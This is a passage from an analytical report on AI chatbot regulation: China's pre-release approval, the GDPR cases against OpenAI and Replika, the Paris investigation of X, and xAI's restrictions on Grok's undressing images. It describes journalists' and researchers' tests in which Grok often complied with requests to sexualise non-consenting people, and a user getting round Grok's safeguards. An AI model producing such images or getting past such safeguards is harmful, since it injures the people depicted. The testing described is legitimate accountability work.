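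The AI Act's bans do not cover offensive text. The new prohibitions concern realistic pictures, video and sound, and the older ones deal with practices such as manipulating people or scoring their social behaviour. A company can offer Europeans a chatbot that calls a prime minister a traitor without breaking Article 5. If the chatbot denies the Holocaust, national criminal law may apply, but the AI Act does not make the chatbot an illegal product. The act does require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but this would not have changed what Grok posted about Donald Tusk.

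### China's approval before release

China regulates text much more strictly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover text, pictures, sound and video generated for the public in China. Article 4 requires output to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as obscenity, violence, ethnic hatred and harmful falsehoods. A chatbot that called China's president a rat would very probably break these rules.

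The measures also settle who is responsible for a chatbot's answers, which India has left open. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a Chinese company can't argue that an answer is someone else's speech because a user asked for it. If a chatbot gives an illegal answer, the provider must stop it, correct the problem (for instance by retraining the model), and report it to the authorities.

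In China, a service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. Officials test the model and can hold back its release, so in practice the company needs their approval. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. India briefly demanded something similar in its March 2024 advisory.

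A technical document of February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, required Chinese companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of the answers to a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a forbidden list. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of those on another list, which included questions about China's political system and history, so a company couldn't pass simply by making its chatbot avoid politics.

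Even this system allows some wrong answers. The first draft of the measures would have required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. The final version only requires effective steps to improve accuracy.

The main American chatbots are not officially available in mainland China. OpenAI does not offer its services there, and Chinese network filters block ChatGPT, Google's services and X. To get approval, an American company would have to train its model to meet China's political requirements and submit it to official tests. It would probably also need a Chinese partner, because China restricts foreign ownership of internet services. Apple connects iPhones to ChatGPT in other countries, but it partnered with Alibaba for phones sold in China, as Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025.

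### South Korea's local representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users about generative AI and label its output, and it adds safety duties for the largest models. It does not require approval for chatbots or specify which opinions they must avoid. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects people in South Korea.

The act requires larger foreign AI companies without an address in South Korea to name a local representative, because a Korean ministry can't easily inspect offices abroad. The duty applies if a company had total annual sales of more than 1 trillion won (very roughly US$700 million), sold more than 10 billion won of AI services, or had at least a million daily users in South Korea. The representative submits safety documents and deals with the ministry. If the representative breaks the rules in that role, the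 law treats the company as having broken them.

The representative mainly makes the company easier to contact. The maximum fine for not appointing one is 30 million won (about US$20,000), a negligible amount for OpenAI or Google, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. India's requirement is harsher because the company's chief compliance officer can be personally liable. The EU also requires foreign providers of most general-purpose models to appoint a representative, but it can impose fines large enough to matter to companies of that size.

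### Is a design rule easier to enforce abroad?

An order about a single post is easy to understand and check but, as in Turkey, the court must issue a new one whenever Grok writes something similar.

A rule about a chatbot's design covers all its future outputs with one decision. Compliance is also easier to investigate than private conversations, because the regulator can open an ordinary account and try a few hundred requests without reading users' chats. Proving that the safeguards were inadequate is difficult, because the company knows its system far better than the regulator does and can argue for years about what was foreseeable or technically possible.

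How a foreign company responds to a rule probably depends less on the kind of rule than on what the company could lose. The group behind Grok has paying users and a Dublin company in the EU, so a fine or a withdrawal would hurt it. The owner of an anonymous undressing site may have only a rented server to lose and can reopen under another name. Even a company that responds may only block users in the country that complained, as the operator of the undressing services did in Australia.

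Requiring approval before release spares the regulator much of this pursuit, because a foreign chatbot without permission never enters the market. But China can keep most people away from foreign chatbots only because it already filters the internet on a huge scale. To do the same, a democracy would have to block ChatGPT for everyone, including students and programmers, until officials had approved its answers. Those officials would be able to influence what it tells people about the government.

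## Reaching the developer through data protection and criminal law

In the spring of 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT there without processing that data, so it switched the service off in Italy for about four weeks. Italy had no law on AI, and its internet providers did not block ChatGPT. The Garante could address its order directly to the company that had trained the model, without having to decide whether ChatGPT was a platform, a search engine or an intermediary.

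Criminal law can also reach the people who run a company. Prosecutors in Paris want judges to place Elon Musk under formal investigation in a case that includes the undressing images and what Grok wrote about Auschwitz.

### Why the developer is responsible for personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable living person. "Processing" means almost anything a company does with that information, from collecting it to erasing it. Most duties fall on the controller, the company that decides why and how to process the information. A controller can be a social network, a newspaper or an AI laboratory, and can be based outside the EU if it offers services to people inside.

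A chatbot company processes personal data when it trains a model on posts that mention real people, and when the model alters a photograph of a recognisable person or makes a true or false statement about a named one. This applies even if nothing is published. Ofcom could not investigate the pictures that standalone Grok made for a single user, but a realistic picture of a recognisable woman is her personal data as soon as the software produces it.

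Four duties matter most for chatbots:

- Lawfulness: the controller needs a legal ground for the processing. For training, companies usually claim a "legitimate interest", which must outweigh the interests of the people in the data. It is hard to think of any ground for undressing a stranger, because she has not agreed and the company's contract is with somebody else.
- Accuracy: the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data.
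- Protection by design and by default: the controller must build safeguards into the product. Posting every altered photograph as a public reply is a default that a regulator could object to.
- Impact assessment: the controller must study the risks before it begins any processing that is likely to endanger people's rights.

X would probably be at least a joint controller under the GDPR, even if it argued that the user decides what happens to a photograph and Grok merely carries out the instruction. The company decides what the tool can do, which requests it refuses and where the result appears. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities may protect a man who alters a colleague's picture for himself, but it does not cover the company that gives him the tool.

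Data protection law is of little use against most of the output that offended governments in 2025. The GDPR does not protect the dead, so it could not have helped Turkey defend the memory of Atatürk, and general Holocaust denial usually concerns no identifiable living person. An insult to a living president is personal data, but a court can't order a company to correct a word like "rat" because it isn't a factual claim.

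### A false murder in Norway

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and gone to prison for 21 years. It got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, which made the false claims more believable.

In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, which applies the GDPR although Norway is outside the EU. Noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false answer, adjust the model and pay a fine. OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version and that ChatGPT could now search the web. The newer version no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb objected that the falsehood might still be in the model. Datatilsynet does not appear to have published a decision.

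A language model has no separate entry about Holmen that can be corrected the way a newspaper corrects an archived article, because the same weights also produce its answers about everything else. There may also have been no false source to delete, since the model probably combined a few true details with the usual pattern of news stories about murdered children.

OpenAI can deal with such an answer in several ways, all of them imperfect:

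- It can let the chatbot search the web. This works when the chatbot actually searches and finds something reliable about the person.
- It can block the name. Late in 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier described as a convicted criminal. A name filter also silences true statements, and affects other people with the same name.
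- It can train the model further. This may remove the answer to the obvious question but leave it available to someone who asks differently, and it can damage other answers.

Other people had already complained about false biographical details. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mentions the Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik and a complaint that noyb filed in Austria in April 2024. The Austrian complaint was about a public figure's wrong date of birth, which OpenAI said it could not suppress without also filtering other information about the person.

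Regulators disagree about how much of this the law requires. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can demand corrections only to its output. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took the stricter view that whether a model contains personal data depends on the case. It added that an authority may order a company to delete a model that it trained unlawfully. If Hamburg is right, a good filter could be enough for Holmen. If the model contains the false statement, OpenAI has to change the model, unless a court decides that doing so goes beyond a "reasonable step".

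### Italy's blocks of Replika and ChatGPT

The Garante acted first against Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It was worried about emotionally fragile users and about children, who could get sexual replies because the service did not check their age. Luka restricted erotic role play that month. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a legal ground in early 2023, informing users poorly and failing to check ages. It also considered the age check Luka later added inadequate, and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model.

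The ChatGPT case began with a software bug that, on 20 March 2023, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers. On 30 March the Garante issued an urgent order against OpenAI, on much broader grounds than the leak. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), it objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, had no legal ground for training on it, gave out false information about them and had no filter to keep out young children.

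On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the block. Several of them protected people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it trained its models, let non-users object to the use of their data, and let them have false statements about themselves corrected or, where correction was technically impossible, have the data deleted. It also had to ask users their ages and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

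On 28 April OpenAI replied that it had met the seven conditions due by then, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI had published a privacy notice, chosen legitimate interest as its legal ground for training, and created forms for objections and deletion requests. The Garante had also asked for a way to correct data, which OpenAI could not yet provide. OpenAI reported that its research was continuing, and the Garante accepted deletion as a substitute.

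The block made OpenAI produce the privacy notice and the forms very quickly, which no fine could have done. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the block with more practical effect than the later fine, but it is too generous in counting an age verification system among the changes made within weeks. In April 2023 users only had to state their age. OpenAI did not tell the Garante until the end of September that it would have a specialist company, Yoti, check ages with identity documents or selfies.

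For the information campaign, OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them on 15 May without agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante protested three days later, and the dispute became one of the grounds for the fine.

### How OpenAI's €15 million fine disappeared

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal ground, and had failed to inform people properly, check users' ages or report the leak to it.

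OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because it held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads any case that affects several countries. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the block, but the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. Less than three weeks earlier, the Garante had begun the proceedings that led to the fine.

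The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the recognition, and it sent Ireland only the part of the case about continuing violations. The judge disagreed, citing a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that a case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already made a final decision. The judge added that an authority's power to act should not depend on whether a violation has ended, because a court would otherwise have to examine the violation before it knew who could rule on it.

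In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take over the allegations, so that the file "merely changes hands". *Establish, Then Escape?*, a summary of an article for the European Law Blog, doubts that Ireland can. Ireland became the lead authority only because of OpenAI's establishment there, which did not exist or was not recognized when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Ireland had no special connection with the launch. If Ireland has no power over that period either, nobody can punish what OpenAI did then.

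The judge's reading of the 2019 opinion is plausible, and it gives companies a clear date. But the opinion is guidance, not legislation, and the judge did not explain how Ireland would gain power over conduct that had already ended. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question if a national court asked it to. The Garante does not appear to have appealed, and Ireland does not appear to have decided anything about ChatGPT's launch.

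The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action about the launch period of generative AI. The Forum overlooks the fine against Luka, which also concerned early 2023. Still, one small fine is not much after authorities in Italy, Spain, Poland, France and Germany began investigating ChatGPT.

The ruling also matters for standalone Grok. xAI's privacy policy for Europe named an American company as the controller, and any national authority can investigate a company that has no recognised base in the EU, so xAI could face many investigations at once. Under the Roman court's reasoning, though, xAI could take all of those cases away from the authorities that opened them if it got a Dublin office recognised as its EU base before those authorities reached a decision.

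### Ireland and Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead data protection regulator for X because X's European company is in Dublin. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on the public posts of users in the EU. X agreed to stop, and made that undertaking permanent in September. The undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, so in April 2025 the Commission could open a new inquiry into Grok's training on European posts.

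According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such court powers over AI before. X accepted the restriction within weeks, whereas GDPR inquiries often take years. Informal pressure has also worked. After talks with the Irish regulator in June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts from the EU. It resumed almost a year later with better notices and an easier way to object.

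The Data Protection Commission's inquiry of February 2026 into the undressing images is about what Grok produced. The regulator is examining whether X's Dublin company had a lawful ground for making and publishing the images, built in adequate protection and carried out an impact assessment. Ofcom and the European Commission are asking a question similar to the last of these. The inquiry covers Grok on X but does not mention the standalone app.

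In November 2026 the Irish regulator intervened again, this time over Grok Bot, an AI agent that can act for its user in other services. X had trained its models on information about people other than the user that Grok Bot gathered while performing these tasks. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing Politico, says that X suspended the practice at the regulator's request.

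The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reports similar promises from several unnamed companies. They had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read, but have agreed not to. The people most at risk were those who had written to somebody with an agent, since they probably did not know the agent existed.

All these interventions concern the data used to train a model. They can stop a company from training on somebody's messages, but a model trained entirely on lawful data can still generate a fake nude image of a woman from a photograph that a user uploads.

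### Four regulators and the undressing images

Regulators in Britain, Canada and Brazil also used data protection law against the undressing images. Their powers differ considerably:

| Regulator | Companies | Latest known step | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Data Protection Commission | X's Dublin company | Opened an inquiry in February 2026; no decision known by early December | Fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; orders to stop processing |
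| Britain, Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | X's Dublin company and X.AI LLC | Opened investigations on 3 February 2026 | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; binding orders |
| Canada, Privacy Commissioner | X Corp. and xAI | Extended an existing investigation to xAI on 15 January 2026 | Recommendations; only the Federal Court can make them binding |
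| Brazil, data protection authority (ANPD) | X | Ordered X to restrict Grok on 11 February 2026 | Fines of up to 2 per cent of Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation; binding orders |

The investigations by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) have the widest scope and, unlike Ofcom's, include X.AI LLC. The ICO is examining whether the companies used people's data lawfully and built enough safeguards into Grok. Britain has left the EU's one-stop shop for data protection, so the ICO does not have to wait for the Irish regulator.

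Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was already investigating how X used Canadians' data to train AI. According to Hendrix and Jahangir, Dufresne called the use of personal data to create intimate deepfakes without consent a growing threat. He can't fine either company, so the outcome depends largely on whether they accept his recommendations or he goes to court.

### Brazil's orders to X

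On 12 January 2026 the Brazilian consumer group IDEC asked the federal government to suspend Grok. Erika Hilton, a member of Brazil's Congress, reported Grok and X to federal prosecutors and the data protection authority, and wanted X itself disabled until they had investigated.

The authorities chose a narrower measure. On 20 January the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer authority, Senacon, jointly recommended that X stop Grok from producing sexualised images of children, and of adults who had not consented. X replied that it had removed thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. The three bodies were not satisfied, partly because their own tests suggested the problem persisted. On 11 February they turned the recommendation into orders and threatened daily fines.

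X had given India much the same answer a month earlier. The Brazilian authorities tested the product, which is a better way to find out whether the company has changed it. They also combined laws that usually apply separately. Data protection law protects the woman in the photograph, consumer law treats Grok as a defective service, and prosecutors can take the company to court for harm to the public as a whole.

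### The Paris investigation

According to Morales (2026), in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*, the French criminal case dates from early 2025, well before the undressing images, and members of parliament had made complaints. The first suspicions concerned X's recommendation algorithms and the fraudulent extraction of data, not its chatbot.

In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had served to disinfect prisoners' surroundings against typhus. This is a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The post stayed online for several days, and Grok later published a correction. Ministers reported the post to the Paris prosecutors, who added it to their existing file, bringing Grok into the case.

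On 2 January 2026 the prosecutors added the undressing images to their investigation, after members of parliament Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel contacted them. itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* quotes the prosecutors as saying the offence carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000.

Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office on 3 February. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for interviews on 20 April. Yaccarino left in July 2025, before the Auschwitz post and the undressing images, so suspicions against her can hardly concern either.

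In March 2026, news reports revealed a suspicion that somebody had deliberately encouraged the controversy over Grok to raise X's value. The known facts fit carelessness at least as well as a plan. Musk did publish a picture of himself in a bikini just before requests for such images multiplied, and heavy use can make a company look more valuable. But he could have posted it as a joke, and the scandal also brought investigations, blocks and restrictions on the product.

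Musk did not appear on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X.AI Holdings, X Corp. and xAI under formal investigation. If any of the five ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as being placed under formal investigation.

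The judges can place a person under formal investigation only if there is serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence. That person then gets access to the file. This step is not a charge or a conviction, and the judges collect evidence on both sides before deciding whether to order a trial. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have announced a formal investigation of Musk or any of the companies.

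### What prosecutors would have to prove

As in Turkey, Grok can't be a defendant in France, so prosecutors need a human who committed or assisted the offence with the required intent. To convict a company, they must normally show that one of its governing bodies or representatives committed the offence on its behalf.

The undressing images fit this framework fairly well, because each one began with a user's request. French law punishes sharing a sexual deepfake with the public or another person without the consent of the person shown. The user can be the main offender and the company an accomplice, but an accomplice must have knowingly helped. xAI probably isn't an accomplice merely because it knew in general that people can misuse an image editor.

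The prosecutors' evidence should therefore be strongest for January 2026. By then governments had complained publicly, and X responded on 8 and 9 January by letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. Prosecutors could present this as a decision by the company to keep supplying a tool that it knew people were using to commit crimes. X could answer that Grok refused many requests, and that the company suspended offenders and tightened the limits within a week. The deepfake offence would probably not cover pictures that a user made in the standalone app and showed to nobody.

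xAI itself blames users. In July 2026 it sued one whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, had also said in January that responsibility lay with users. In criminal law this is only half an answer, because a guilty user is exactly what makes it possible to convict an accomplice.

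The Auschwitz post is much harder to prosecute, since a chatbot wrote it and no employee read it first. French law assigns responsibility for unlawful statements online in a fixed order, usually starting with the director of the publication, then the author, then the producer of the service. Where this order applies, companies are exempt from criminal liability. Prosecutors would have to show that X published Grok's post instead of merely hosting it, identify the person who held one of these roles, and address the likelihood that this person had never seen the text.

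France's Constitutional Council limited such liability in 2011, ruling that the person who runs a discussion site is not guilty, merely as its producer, of a user's message he did not know about before it appeared. That ruling protects people who give others a place to speak, and a court might not extend it to a company whose own software wrote the message. Even so, the prosecutors' best argument may concern the days after the post appeared, when people had complained and X could have removed it.

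To convict Musk, prosecutors would need more than his ownership of the company. They would need evidence of what he personally knew, ordered or allowed, such as messages about loosening Grok's limits or keeping the image feature available. An instruction to make a chatbot less politically correct shows that he accepted offensive answers, but not that he intended the chatbot to deny the Holocaust.

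A data protection authority has less to prove than a prosecutor. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that an authority can fine a company for a negligent violation without identifying the manager responsible. The authority can also impose far higher fines than a criminal court. A French court can fine a company up to five times the maximum for an individual, or €300,000 for an offence with a €60,000 maximum, so for a group of this size the criminal case mainly threatens its executives.

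### Is the case political?

Musk denied the first accusations in July 2025, when the case concerned X's algorithms and data, and called it a "politically motivated criminal investigation". Complaints from politicians had helped start the case, and French officials have an obvious interest of their own in whether X favours certain political views.

A prosecutor's book has since given Musk's side another argument. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported in August that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutors' office, described her struggle with Musk in *Cybercombattante* and called for him to be placed under formal investigation. The book was due out on 2 September, while the judges were still considering the same request. A French prosecutor is a party to the case and may argue for a conviction, but making her case in a book for the public makes the office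 look less detached.

The accusation of political motives is weakest for the sexual images, because regulators in countries with very different governments objected to them, as did many Americans. It is stronger for the Auschwitz post, because the same words would be legal in the United States, although France applies its ban to its own citizens too. Investigating judges are also independent of the government, whereas prosecutors are subordinate to the justice minister, although the minister may not instruct them in individual cases.

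Musk can make these arguments to the judges without conceding anything, but he would have to answer their summons or send lawyers. France can still try him in his absence, but it would then need American help to enforce a prison sentence, unless he travelled to France or to another country willing to hand him over.

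## What the companies changed, and for which users

X and xAI announced several changes to Grok in January 2026. Some applied to everyone and others only in certain countries, and hardly any mentioned Grok's own app and website. A conviction in France would punish people for what Grok did but wouldn't change the program, so the protection of a woman whose photograph a stranger could upload depends on what the companies have changed and for which users.

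### Three kinds of compliance

A chatbot company can remove past output, geoblock a feature, or change the system for everyone.

Companies remove past output by deleting a post or hiding it in the country that objected, as X did with Grok's insults in Turkey. This takes staff time for each item and doesn't change the chatbot's later answers. Removal can also easily be incomplete. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children the Center for Countering Digital Hate found in its sample were still on X, according to Engadget. After X deleted a post, anyone with the picture's direct address could still open it.

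To geoblock a feature, the company uses each user's internet address, phone number, app store or payment card to estimate their location. Its software then applies a rule for that country, such as hiding a button or tightening a filter, without changing the model. This is cheap to build, and the company keeps the feature's users in other countries. But its lawyers have to work out what is illegal in each country, and users can get around the simplest version with a VPN.

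A company can change the system for everyone by training the model to refuse, adding a filter for all users or withdrawing the feature. This usually has the greatest drawbacks, because a cautious filter also blocks harmless requests, and the company loses business in countries where the feature is legal. X had a lot of traffic to lose. Conger and colleagues reported that its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that four days of heavy use had brought the highest engagement in X's history, though he did not mention the images.

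An outsider can tell these measures apart by testing from several countries. If an old post is missing in every country, X has probably deleted it; if it is missing in only one, X has hidden it there. To test a feature, people in several countries, including at least one where the requested picture is legal, need to send the same request at about the same time. Refusals only where the picture is illegal suggest geoblocking, while refusals everywhere, from a chatbot that used to comply, suggest a change to the whole system.

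Testers also have to repeat each request. If Grok complies half the time, one refusal in Jakarta and one picture in London don't show that its restrictions differ between the two places. A VPN is a poor substitute for a tester in the country, since the company may determine a user's location from the account's phone number or payment card.

### From blaming users to restricting Grok

X's safety team first responded officially to the undressing images on Saturday 3 January, after nearly a week of complaints. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the team blamed the people who had asked for illegal images, warned them they could lose their accounts and face legal action, and did not apologise for how Grok worked. Musk wrote much the same that day.

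This was a promise to remove content and punish users, but Grok itself carried on as before. Early the following week, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of pictures from Grok's account and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had kept up their old rate, the limit alone would have cut the number of images by more than three quarters. X later said the limit helped to hold abusers accountable, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today. A payment card does make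 a user easier to trace, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress strangers in images. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction" instead of removing the capability.

X announced its main restrictions late on 14 January. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that the block on editing photographs applied worldwide, while the block on generating pictures, which apparently means drawing a real person from a description, applied only where such pictures are illegal. Some news reports conflated the two restrictions, including Kurtenbach's (2026) Associated Press report, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, which described the editing restriction as if it also depended on local law.

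The announcement also distinguished between the ways of reaching Grok:

| | Grok's public account on X | Grok's private chat on X | Grok's own app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a photo to put a real person in revealing clothing | Blocked worldwide | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Generating a picture of a real person in a bikini, underwear or similar | Blocked where illegal | Blocked where illegal | Not mentioned |
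| Making any image at all | Subscribers only | No limit announced | No limit announced |

The worldwide block gave the most protection to women who are not famous, because Grok needs a photograph to produce a likeness of someone who isn't in its training data. An actress whose face appears often in that data had less protection. A subscriber could apparently still ask Grok's account to draw her in a bikini in a country where such pictures are legal.

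X did not name the countries where it considered the pictures illegal, and a list would have been hard to write. Even in Britain, which has laws on fake intimate images, it is doubtful whether a bikini picture counts as intimate.

### What the dates show about cause

The main events of January 2026 came in this order:

| Date | Governments and politicians | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India sends X a notice; Paris prosecutors add the images to their investigation | |
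| 3 January | Malaysia's regulator writes to X and xAI | X blames users |
| 5 January | Ofcom demands an explanation | |
| 8–9 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026; three US senators write to Apple and Google | X limits image requests to subscribers |
| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens its investigation | |
| 14 January | California opens an investigation | X announces its main restrictions |
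| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its investigation | |

The order of events rules out a few explanations. Indonesia's block cannot have caused the subscriber limit, which came first, and the Commission's formal investigation cannot have caused the restrictions of 14 January, although X may have anticipated it. The promises that ended the Asian blocks also came after X's main announcement. But at least six authorities had acted before that announcement, and it is impossible to tell from the dates which of them influenced X.

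Much of the change in Grok's output on X probably came before California acted, although the state opened its investigation on the day X gave way. By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's pictures on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. AI Forensics takes this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. The subscriber limit may also have contributed, if paying users asked for different things.

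Apple was also pressing the companies at the time, though this did not become public until April. In their letter, quoted in Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, the senators argued that doing nothing would undermine Apple's and Google's claims that their app stores are safer than downloading apps directly. Apple replied that it had found both X and Grok in breach of its rules and had demanded a content moderation plan. It rejected the first fix as inadequate. It then decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that the Grok app had not, according to Apple's reply as quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Apple threatened to remove the Grok app and approved it only after further changes.

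MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) goes too far in concluding that Apple was "the instigator of the changes", because India, France and Malaysia had all acted by 3 January, and Apple's warning is dated only to that month. Apple did have unusual power over the companies, though. It could hold back each new version of the app until it was satisfied, and removing the app would have affected new iPhone users in every country. It also objected specifically to the Grok app, which X's announcement had left out. Advertisers may also have pressed X, but they can do so privately and leave without giving a reason.

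X's wording suggests that foreign law had some influence, since a company worried only about Apple would have had little reason to block pictures "where it's illegal". The regulator's influence is much clearer in the case of X's age checks, which the company changed immediately after Ofcom pointed out a specific fault.

### Tests of Grok on X

The restrictions had obvious gaps on the first day. On the afternoon of 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) found that non-paying users could still alter a picture on X by clicking it and choosing the edit button. Staff at The Verge could also undress people in photos that day.

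Grok's public account improved. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January it largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A filter that blocks particular garments would produce this result. A filter that checked whether the picture sexualises a real person would have stopped more of these requests, but it would also have wrongly blocked more ordinary fashion and sports photos.

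Three months later, NBC News reporters searched X for recent examples. *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* describes dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women from the previous month, many of them pop stars and actresses. None was naked, and none appeared to be a minor. Users had stopped asking for bikinis and instead asked Grok to change poses, swap clothing or make video clips. Grok refused or ignored many of these requests, and there seemed to be far fewer pictures than in January. After NBC News shared its findings with the company, most of the images disappeared from X.

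NBC News did not take a random sample, so its review can't show how often Grok failed. But its reporters found dozens of pictures in a month, compared with thousands an hour in early January, so the number had fallen sharply even if they missed most of the pictures. The restrictions on X probably worked fairly well at reducing the volume, but poorly at stopping determined users. Malaysia's regulator, which had promised to watch the company closely, told NBC News in April that it was not currently investigating.

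### Tests of private requests and the standalone app

Users who asked Grok privately faced much weaker restrictions. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain ran the most careful published trial, reported in full in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They uploaded photographs of themselves and each other, all clothed, and asked Grok to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the person pictured had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or sex acts.

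Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests from reporters. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The compliance rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but with so few requests, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Grok replied that a request was inappropriate in only seven cases across both rounds. In many of the other cases where it didn't comply, it returned an error message, nothing at all or a picture of somebody else, so some of the apparent refusals may have been accidents.

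The reporters put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. According to Reuters' account of a Dutch court hearing in March, which NBC News cites, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalized for what malicious users did. No company can stop all abuse, but the competitors' refusals weaken xAI's main excuse, because these were plain requests that Grok usually granted.

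Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, could still generate photorealistic nudity on Grok's standalone website "in ways that Grok on X cannot", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*. Over the same days, other users complained that they could no longer make what they used to, so xAI may have been tightening the website's restrictions unevenly.

On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Outsiders can't draw a random sample of private chats, and the ones they can find are presumably those that users chose to share, so this doesn't show that most people use Grok for pornography. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that the next day Grok refused Euronews' own request for a sexual image. A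 single refusal is also weak evidence, especially compared with the Reuters trial a week later.

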